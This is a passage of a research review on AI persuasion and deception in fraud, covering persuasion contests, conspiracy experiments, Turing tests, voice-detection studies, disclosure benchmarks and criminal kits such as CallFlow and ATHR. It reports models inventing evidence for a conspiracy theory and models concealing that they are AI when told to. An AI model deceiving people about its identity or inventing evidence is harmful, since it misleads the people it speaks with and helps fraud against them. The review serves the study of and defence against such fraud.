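The gain from conversation could come from adapting to the other person or from giving them more to read. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so participants read far more than 200 words. A fair test of adaptation would need a fixed text of the same length. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues was much larger, so conversation probably does help, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from responding to what the person has just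 said.

### Contests with skilled persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which AI beat every group of human persuaders. Across the experiments, the AI and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each persuader argued by text for one of ten British policies.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Points gained over control |
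|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues and eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to use information | About 12.9 |

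The tournament's top performers came from a field of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Once the researchers allowed for luck, none of the 275 people they assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Their scores rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They remained 4.1 points behind the AI, which did slightly better in this experiment than its overall average.

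Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This decline is reassuring about elections, but less so about fraud, because a caller only needs the target to believe the story until the payment goes through.

### More claims in less time

The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 in the AI's.

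Slowing the AI down also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, so the experiment alone can't show that the claims made the difference. But ratings for strength of argument and how much people had learned fell the most. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

This also helps explain why coaching did so little. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so coaching would be expected to add about half a point. This experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size.

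The researchers don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. This last explanation would suit a deceiver best, since the target wouldn't have to follow any of the arguments.

Another explanation is that models sound more certain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, linked part of one model's success to words such as "completely" and "totally". In the expert contests, though, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won, so certainty can't explain much of its lead there.

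The slower AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, so for an agent posing as a person, added credibility could make up for some of the lost persuasiveness. The agent in the romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues wrote short, sometimes delayed messages too, and it still won more trust than its human partners did.

### False claims persuade too

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

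The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model pushed to produce many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

When researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the inaccurate share of its claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

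Deception depends more on whether people notice false claims, and in the expert contests they mostly didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relationship to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who wants to mislead people about policy can therefore expect most false claims to go unnoticed, at least during the conversation.

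Telling chatbots to be truthful doesn't fully solve the problem either. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, instructing their chatbots to be respectful and fact-based. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the work, reports that discussing policy persuaded people better than discussing personality. Despite the instruction to be fact-based, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

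The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that these chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports a shift of about 10 to 14 points on a less familiar question, whether to legalise psychedelics. If people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less, that could help fraudsters, because few people have a settled opinion about whether their account has a problem.

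### Talking people into the wrong answer

The most direct comparison of honest and dishonest persuasion comes from a quiz in which Liu and colleagues offered people money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024), tried to steer them on every question. The researchers randomly chose whether the partner should argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, and paid the human partners for succeeding. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

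| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

People accepted Claude's wrong answer 46% of the time and a human partner's 35% of the time. These rates overstate the deception, because people answering alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. The fall in correct answers is a better measure, and it was 15 points for Claude and 8 for the human partners.

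Claude's lies moved the scores slightly more than its honest arguments did, but they had more room to do so, because more answers would have been right than wrong without Claude's influence. If nobody moved in the opposite direction to the one Claude wanted, its honest arguments corrected about two in five of the answers that would have been wrong, while its lies spoiled about one in five of those that would have been right. This suggests that people resisted the lies better than the honest arguments, though the lies were still effective.

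A follow-up experiment found that DeepSeek v3 outperformed people only at deception, where 35% accepted its wrong answers and 28% accepted wrong answers from humans. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison wasn't randomised.

Claude also lost some of its influence as the quiz went on. Compliance with it started about 13 points above compliance with humans and fell by about a point per question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. After this happened, overall compliance with Claude was 61%, compared with 73% otherwise. Compliance with human partners showed no such drop.

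An agent may therefore lose more than a person does when a target sees through one of its lies. But the quiz was a harsh test, because Claude had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time, whereas a fraudster can tell the truth about nearly everything until asking for money.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave the model more freedom to lie. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with permission to lie, did about as well.

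One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then used a second conversation to correct the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

The truth had some advantages. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a correction, people who had heard the false case were also more sceptical, on average, than at the start. In a fraud, a friend or a bank employee could provide the correction, but only if the target talks to them before paying.

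Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points, so a filter that looks for false statements would miss much of this effect.

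Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and its persuasive skill lowered belief by 14 points. Its developer had evidently made it less likely to mislead.

### From changed minds to actions

A fraudster needs the target to act, and changing the target's mind may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A phisher might ask for the same details, although these campaigns were genuine. Conversations lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment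 and 19.7 in another.

Telling the model to provide information about the issue worked best for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points. The next best were getting people to plan how they would act and building up from small commitments. Both resemble a social engineer's step-by-step approach more than a debater's style.

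The researchers found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. They compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI that beats others by 4 points at changing people's views on policy will beat them by a similar margin at getting people to give money.

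In the last of the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested a request for money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. People had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3p per person and the canvassers by 6.6p. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, so information may still have helped, as long as it was about the donation itself.

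This is the strongest evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do with their money, but the sum was tiny and the participants had only just received it. The canvassers also had to type, although they usually talk to people. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

A shopping assistant that serves an advertiser comes closer to deception, because its advice may not be in the shopper's interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across five conditions, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random. Choosing the wrong book costs very little, though, so this study also doesn't show what people would do with their savings.

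### At speaking speed

The expert contests were entirely in writing. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, one 294-word reply would take roughly two minutes to say. The six replies in a typical conversation would take nearly 12 minutes, which is longer than most people would listen to a stranger talk about a parcel.

A phone call would slow the AI down and also speed up its human opponents. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in text, including thinking time, and a person can speak more than four times as fast. The AI might keep some advantage because it can produce facts without having to remember them, but a human caller can work from notes.

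Some field evidence comes from debt collection, where callers ask for real money that people may not want to give up. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to people late in repaying loans and found AI "substantially less effective than human callers". Having humans take over six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss further payments.

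In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, the researchers suggest that AI may be worse than people at getting someone to make a promise that feels binding. If so, a fraudster's agent that passed for a person might partly avoid this weakness. The paper dates from March 2025, before the current voice models, so newer AI callers could do better.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* points the other way. In two randomised field experiments with a loan collection firm, AI agents that didn't disclose that they were AI displayed the required emotions more accurately than human staff. They collected 49% to 94% more than staff when the emotion suited the situation, but displaying an emotion accurately didn't always improve the result. An agent that can sound stern or sympathetic at the right moment could be dangerous on the phone even if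 it says no more than a human caller.

### Lying about who is speaking

People can judge an argument about tax policy without knowing much about the speaker, but the argument in a fraud usually depends on who the speaker is. For example, a target who doubts that a caller works for the bank has no reason to act on the caller's warning that an account is at risk.

The risk of exposure also grows quickly with the number of claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each claim has a 2% chance of exposing the caller. An agent that makes 12 claims has about a 22% chance of exposure, and one that makes 37 has about a 53% chance. ViKing lost a call this way when it made up a name for the chief executive. A model arguing about policy hardly faces this risk, because the rest of its case can still stand if one statistic looks wrong.

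Participants in the persuasion experiments also had little reason to be on guard. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that, unlike voters in a real campaign, they had agreed to take part after a briefing. A target who suspects a motive may respond quite differently. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models are less persuasive to people who think the models are biased.

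That finding could also favour a deceiver, who hides the motive that would make people suspicious. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots changed participants' views even though participants knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them. An agent with a believable pretext might be even more persuasive, at least until someone checks the pretext.

The best argument for transfer is that persuasion and deception require much the same skills in each message. A model arguing for a policy has to understand an objection, give a plausible reply, and stay consistent with what it has already said. The man in the parcel call did all of this when the woman said she hadn't ordered anything. GPT-4o did it with invented evidence in the conversation about aircraft. General improvements in conversation would therefore probably help with both, even if nobody trained a model specifically to lie.

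A direct test would have the same model make the same request to two randomly chosen groups. The model would tell one group truthfully who it represents and what it wants, and give the other a false identity and purpose. None of these experiments did that. The quiz came closest, but its participants knew that their partner might mislead them, and the partner didn't claim to be anyone in particular.

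Until someone runs such a test, the persuasion results probably apply best to the investment pitch in romance baiting. The pitch can happen in text, and the target already trusts the sender and has time to read it. Much of the pitch consists of claims of fact, such as how a trading platform works or what other investors have earned, and a model can produce dozens of these in seconds.

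## Do people notice the machine, and does disclosure protect them?

People usually don't notice the machine. In short text chats, they mistake a suitably instructed model for the human at least half the time, and on the phone they suspect human callers of being AI about as readily as they suspect AI callers. Telling people they are talking to an AI makes them feel less close to it, but the AI can still influence them. Most models will also hide that they are AI if instructed to.

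### Choosing between a person and a program

The best-known test of whether a machine can pass for a person is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, and both tried to seem human. After five minutes, the interrogator decided which was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen in half of its games.

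| Program | Wins, 5-minute games | Wins, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without a persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | not tested |

The poor results of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, show that the interrogators were paying some attention. The 15-minute games were a replication with 205 new participants, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages but did no better against the language models.

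GPT-4.5's 73% is stranger than a tie would have been, because interrogators could evidently tell it apart from people to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Jones and Bergen suggest that it matched people's idea of a human better than the actual humans did. The humans were just being themselves, while the model had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang.

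The models needed that persona to win. In UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model seems to have done both. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to a model and had it write the persona. ChatGPT 5.2 then played that persona in Finnish, a language with far less training data than English. The researchers had predicted that Finns would spot the model. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

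There were too few games to prove that the two were indistinguishable. Among judges who made a decision, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%. The researchers told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue. They note that another implementation of the test, in 2025, produced different results.

Unlike a fraudster's target, a judge in these tests knows that one of the two conversation partners is a program, is trying to identify it, and can compare its answers with a person's. But a target may have weeks instead of 15 minutes, and can check a story outside the conversation, for example by phoning the company involved.

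### Suspicion of every voice

In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, listeners correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. The 70.3% figure therefore overstates how well they could tell the two apart.

A listener who ignored the sound and called 70% of all voices AI would correctly label 70% of the AI voices and 30% of the human ones, close to the survey's results. The 70.3% accuracy on AI voices therefore doesn't show much ability to tell the voices apart, because people also called most of the human voices AI.

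Psychologists separate ability from habit with a measure called sensitivity, or $d'$. If $H$ is the share of AI voices that listeners call AI, and $F$ is the share of human voices that they also call AI, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A listener with no ability has a $d'$ of zero, however suspicious they are. If everyone who failed to recognise a human voice called it AI, $F$ was between 54.2% and 75.7%, and $d'$ was between 0.43 and −0.16. The top of that range is a weak ability, and the bottom is slightly worse than none. This is a rough calculation, because the 70.3% is an average over several voice models and stories.

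Such a judgement has very little practical value. If 100 of every 1,000 calls came from an AI, these listeners would correctly flag about 70 of them, but would also flag between 488 and 681 of the 900 human callers. A flagged call would then have a 9% to 13% chance of being from an AI, compared with 10% for any call.

In a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found a $d'$ of about zero. Their 22 participants heard 16 clips of scam-call openings, in which people and AI voices read the same scripts. Participants were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers describe this as below chance, which is misleading because they counted every "unsure" answer as wrong. The $d'$ and the direction of the bias are more informative. These listeners leaned slightly towards "human", while those in the larger survey leaned towards "AI". Suspicion seems to vary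 from study to study, but listeners in both were poor at telling the voices apart.

Suspicion of real voices may also be growing. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech held steady, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. These listeners still recognised real speech much more often than those in the phone survey, perhaps because a scam story makes any voice sound suspicious. Heiding and colleagues found that listeners rated AI voices worse on every measure when the script was a scam than when it was harmless.

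A listener who distrusts every unexpected caller is at least somewhat protected, whoever is calling. But that distrust also makes it harder for honest callers, such as a bank's real fraud department, to be believed.

### The wrong clues

People often rely on signs that used to distinguish humans from machines. In the Finnish test, judges treated colloquial language as evidence of a human in 23 rounds of questions. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners took pauses and fillers such as "um" as signs of a person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the artificial voices. Some listeners also judged a voice artificial because it was too smooth or too flat, and flatness was taken as a sign of a machine in several of the human recordings.

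Familiarity with AI didn't help people detect it. In the phone survey, people who never used AI identified 54.4% of AI voices, compared with 51.2% for frequent users. (Both figures are well below 70.3%, so they must come from a different calculation, but the comparison between the groups still matters.) Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted success in the Turing tests. The 41% or so of Bhatti and colleagues' participants who had attended a security awareness programme misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group. Regular users mostly know how a chatbot writes by default, and a persona removes much of that style.

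The interrogators who did best in the Turing tests said something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions. Few did either, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the tactics worked or whether better judges happened to choose them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Questions about experiences such as falling in love may fail because models are trained on many descriptions of them.

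Spotting the machine might not protect people. In the phone survey, listeners' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the caller seemed. This is only a correlation, and listeners who had already decided to comply might have rated the caller as persuasive for that reason. Ratings of persuasiveness, trustworthiness and humanness also rose and fell together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, if sounding human were essential to a scam, it should have been a stronger predictor.

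### Obvious afterwards

At the end of the week-long romance-baiting trial, Gressel and colleagues told the 22 volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI, and 20 correctly identified it. But only some had doubted it during the week, and it had talked nearly all of those out of their doubts.

The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias. Once people knew an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or excused. The researchers add that fraud victims also tend to recognise the warning signs only after the deception comes out.

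Hindsight doesn't explain why people chose the right partner, though it can make them feel they knew all along. If the two partners had been indistinguishable, at least 20 of 22 people would have guessed correctly by chance only about once in 16,500 trials. The chats must have contained clues, such as the AI's wide knowledge or the time it introduced itself twice. The volunteers had seen those clues but had no reason to connect them with a machine, because the researchers had told them both partners were people.

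This result is more encouraging than those of the Turing tests, and suggests that a specific warning at the right moment could help. But the volunteers learned that exactly one of their two partners was an AI, which made their task much easier than a real target's. Someone with one new friend online has nobody to compare them with and isn't told that a machine is involved. A newer agent might also leave fewer clues.

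### What the label changes

People who can't spot an AI could be told they are talking to one. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested how this disclosure affects a developing friendship. In the study, 492 German students exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. Some pairs made small talk, while others discussed personal subjects such as their most treasured memory. The students then showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness.

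When students believed that every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real people when discussing personal subjects, with average closeness scores of 4.48 and 3.85. Humans scored higher on small talk, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI revealed more about its invented self in answering personal questions than people revealed about themselves, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. The researchers suggest that people hold back with strangers because opening up is risky, a risk the AI doesn't face.

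In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. The label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. The students read the same answers under both labels, so the drop came from what they believed about the partner. They also wrote less to a supposed AI, but they still grew about one point closer to it during the exchange, compared with 1.2 points for a supposed human.

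The study's title says that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is more than the statistics establish. The published averages imply that the AI's lead shrank from 0.63 points under the human label to almost nothing under the AI label. But the test of whether the label changed the lead wasn't significant ($p = 0.155$), so the shrinkage could be due to chance.

The AI's answers also came from an older Google model, PaLM 2, which had written them in advance, so it never responded to anything a student said. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it is weak evidence about deception that adapts to the person. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, which would have been closer to fraud, but they dropped the measure because 47% of the students handed over the maximum.

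Chatbots can also persuade people after disclosure. Lin and colleagues' election chatbots changed people's views, and Zhan and colleagues' malicious chatbots collected personal details, although the participants in both cases knew they were talking to a chatbot. These experiments had no group that thought it was talking to a person, so disclosure may have weakened the effect, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

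How much disclosure protects someone therefore depends on what they must believe for the fraud to work. In romance baiting, the target must believe in a person who doesn't exist, so disclosing the AI would ruin most of these scams. A fake bank call can work without a human caller, because real banks use automated calls too. Fraudsters used OTP Agency's automated calls to collect passcodes. The target of such a call needs to know whom the caller represents, which an AI disclosure doesn't reveal.

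### Asking the machine

In *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and wrote or said what they would do to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 responses used the obvious defence of asking directly. Others asked about the other party's life or requested something a program might struggle with, such as a video call. More than a third didn't test the other party's identity at all, partly because some participants misunderstood the task.

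People asked direct questions less often in dating conversations, probably because asking could offend a real match. Yet an honest answer would help most in romance baiting. Asking for a video call is less rude but may not give a reliable answer, because Gressel and colleagues report that operators in the scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls.

People who do ask whether they are talking to an AI may not get a truthful answer. Gressel and colleagues describe honest disclosure as a central safeguard that people expect of commercial models. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the human persona from their trial, which included an instruction never to reveal that it was an AI. They put five ordinary questions to each model 20 times. Some asked whether it was an AI, and others objected that the deception was unethical or uncomfortable. None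 of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

Unlike that test, in which the operator wants the model to lie, the main part of *RealityTest* gives the model a role to play but no instruction about its identity. Disclosure rates in reply to a direct question ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, followed closely by GPT-5.1 at 86%, while the older GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time. The benchmark counts both lies and evasive answers as failures to disclose.

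The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model. Models were also less likely to disclose in scam scenarios than in customer service, even though nothing in their instructions mentioned disclosure. A target who gets an evasive answer might therefore do better to ask again in different words, at least if nobody has told the model to hide its identity.

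When somebody has told a model to hide that it is an AI, asking it again will rarely help. The researchers gave the three best text models and the three best speech models a one-sentence instruction to conceal that they were AI, and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%. These models did better than the three in the earlier test, but they still usually lied when told to, so this would hardly deter a fraudster. Newer models have been released since and may behave differently.

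### Disclosure laws

Laws now require some AI systems to identify themselves. *RealityTest* cites California's BOT Act, in effect since July 2019, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which it says applies from 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires transparency from the companies that provide certain AI systems and the organisations that use them.

These laws suit ordinary cases best. When the benchmark's researchers surveyed 503 people in the UK, nearly two-thirds had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, and the great majority of the cases they described involved customer service. A business that wants to comply can clear up that confusion with one sentence at the start of a call.

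A syndicate that already commits fraud and holds trafficked workers won't add a disclosure just because Article 50 requires one. The law could still hinder the syndicate if it required model suppliers to make their models disclose that they are AI whatever an operator's instructions. The tested models mostly fail to do this. Even that requirement wouldn't affect a model that the syndicate had downloaded and altered.

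Disclosure by honest businesses might also help indirectly, by teaching people to expect an announcement whenever a machine calls. An AI that skipped the announcement would then stand out, but only to people who could tell it was an AI.

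## Do criminals rely on AI to hold the conversation, and does it pay?

Criminals mostly don't rely on AI to hold the conversation. In the best-documented cases, a person still talks to the target, while AI drafts replies, translates, or helps build supporting software. Two criminal kits that security firms described in 2026 include AI agents meant to hold a whole phone call, but neither firm identifies anyone an agent deceived. One estimate puts the profit from an AI caller at about $3 an hour at best, but modest changes to the assumptions can eliminate that profit or multiply it.

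### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues give the fullest account of who talks to targets, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. In one Myanmar division, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust. For that division, the researchers used floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel.

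Much of this work is sorting targets. One worker recalled having to learn each target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because nobody wants to spend weeks on them. If software handled the conversations, a syndicate could keep talking to many of these people. Automation might therefore harm people whom scammers now drop, even if it were never better than a worker at deceiving the most promising targets.

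So far, AI has mostly helped the workers. They use ChatGPT daily for drafts and translation, and managers hand out collections of prompts that have worked well before. Some compounds have also tried having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once. Gressel and colleagues class these trials as "emerging", their label for practices that fewer than 35% of the 34 later interviewees described.

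Trials like these could lead to full automation without anyone planning it. A worker under pressure to meet a quota might start sending the model's drafts without reading them, which would leave the model holding the conversation.

The last stage, which senior specialists handle, looks harder to automate because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to respond to the target's resistance while managing the fake trading platform. A few hours of the specialist's time cost little compared with what the target may lose, so there is less to gain from using cheap software. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if AI takes over the earlier stages.

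The software that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated in August 2026 fits this division of labour. Witts describes one app, Editone, into which a worker loads a victim's profile and a fabricated persona to get more convincing replies. Another app tracks how far the fraud has progressed with each victim and sets daily contact targets, with punishment for workers who miss them. Since punishment only makes sense for human workers, the makers evidently expect their customers to keep using people. The demonstration doesn't show how many compounds use these tools.

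The interviews would probably be slow to pick up a shift from human workers to AI, because Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and a syndicate that had replaced its workers with software would leave few survivors to interview. Police records have a similar bias, because a call centre is easier to find than a rented server. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, describes the dismantling of a network in Noida, India, in December 2025. Indian police raided its call centre and arrested six people over scams that had taken $48.7 million, with more than 600 American victims. Cases like this show that human callers still steal a lot of money, but they reveal little about any fraud that operates without a call centre.

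### Callers for hire

Criminals who attack companies by phone also pay people to do the talking. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (2026) describes Work Panel, a web console that its developer appears to sell to several criminal groups. Okta sells sign-in software, and its customers are among the targets of the groups that use the console.

Work Panel divides the job between three kinds of user. A caller looks up a company's employees in a commercial contact database, phones one, and keeps that person talking while they enter their details on a fake sign-in page. A manager watches the victim's progress on another screen and changes the page to match what the caller is saying. An administrator runs the websites and can secretly watch the callers' screens.

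The callers never see the passwords they help to steal. Okta explains this as a precaution against callers taking the passwords and selling them to a competitor. It also makes the callers easy to replace. Criminals recruit them through underground channels and pay them for each successful capture.

In Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), published six months earlier, the researcher Moussa Diallo said that demand for phone fraud was so high that criminals were selling callers' expertise as a service. So in 2026 at least some criminals thought human callers were worth paying for. Work Panel could make automation easier later because it already separates talking from everything else. An operator could replace the caller with an AI agent and leave the rest of the system alone.

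Okta thinks Work Panel's developer probably built the console with a lot of help from AI coding tools, judging partly by the look of its design. A count of all crimes involving AI could therefore include this one, even though a person chose every word the victim heard.

A cloned voice is also no evidence that a model composed the words, because a person can speak through voice-changing software. Google Cloud reports that attackers have imitated executives' voices in calls to company help desks. It also reports that voice phishing, with or without AI, accounted for 23% of the cloud-related security incidents in its 2026 *M-Trends* report.

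### Two kits with AI callers

CallFlow is the clearest example of a criminal product meant to work without human callers. The security firm Group-IB found it while investigating Balonx Sistema, a service that rents out tools by the week for phishing customers of Mexican banks. CallFlow uses much the same chain of components as ViKing, with a synthetic voice called Carolina in the role of a bank employee.

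The evidence for CallFlow is stronger than an advertisement. Group-IB found its code in an online repository and examined its control panel, which contained campaigns against several banks and a list of phone numbers associated with one of them. Somebody was at least preparing to use it. But Group-IB calls CallFlow "an active development project" and presents no recording of a call to a victim.

Group-IB reports that the criminals had stolen details from more than 1,100 people through the wider Balonx service since October 2025. The service's main tool is a set of fake bank pages, which a human operator can change while the victim is using them. Group-IB does not link any of the 1,100 to a CallFlow conversation.

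Group-IB estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos, or about $99,000, from 12 steady users. This equals what 12 subscribers would pay over 24 weeks at the higher weekly price of 6,000 pesos. The figure therefore appears to be subscription fees for the whole service, so it provides little evidence of how much money the subscribers stole and doesn't show what CallFlow earned.

Some of Group-IB's stronger claims go beyond its evidence. It says that most victims couldn't tell the calls from those of a human operator, but describes no test of this. It also says that one operator could run hundreds of calls at once, but the software's default limit is 30. Even if the limit can be raised, that wouldn't show that anyone has run hundreds of calls at once. Group-IB sells fraud detection services and recommends them in the same article.

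The other kit, ATHR, offers a choice of a person or an AI agent to talk to targets. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) reports that ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The fraud starts with an email that describes a supposed security problem and gives a phone number. If an AI agent takes the target's call, it works through a 10-section script and eventually asks for a six-digit verification code.

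This design avoids one of the problems that sceptics emphasise, the difficulty of getting anyone's attention. Unlike people who receive a cold call, those who ring the number have already read the email and taken it seriously enough to act.

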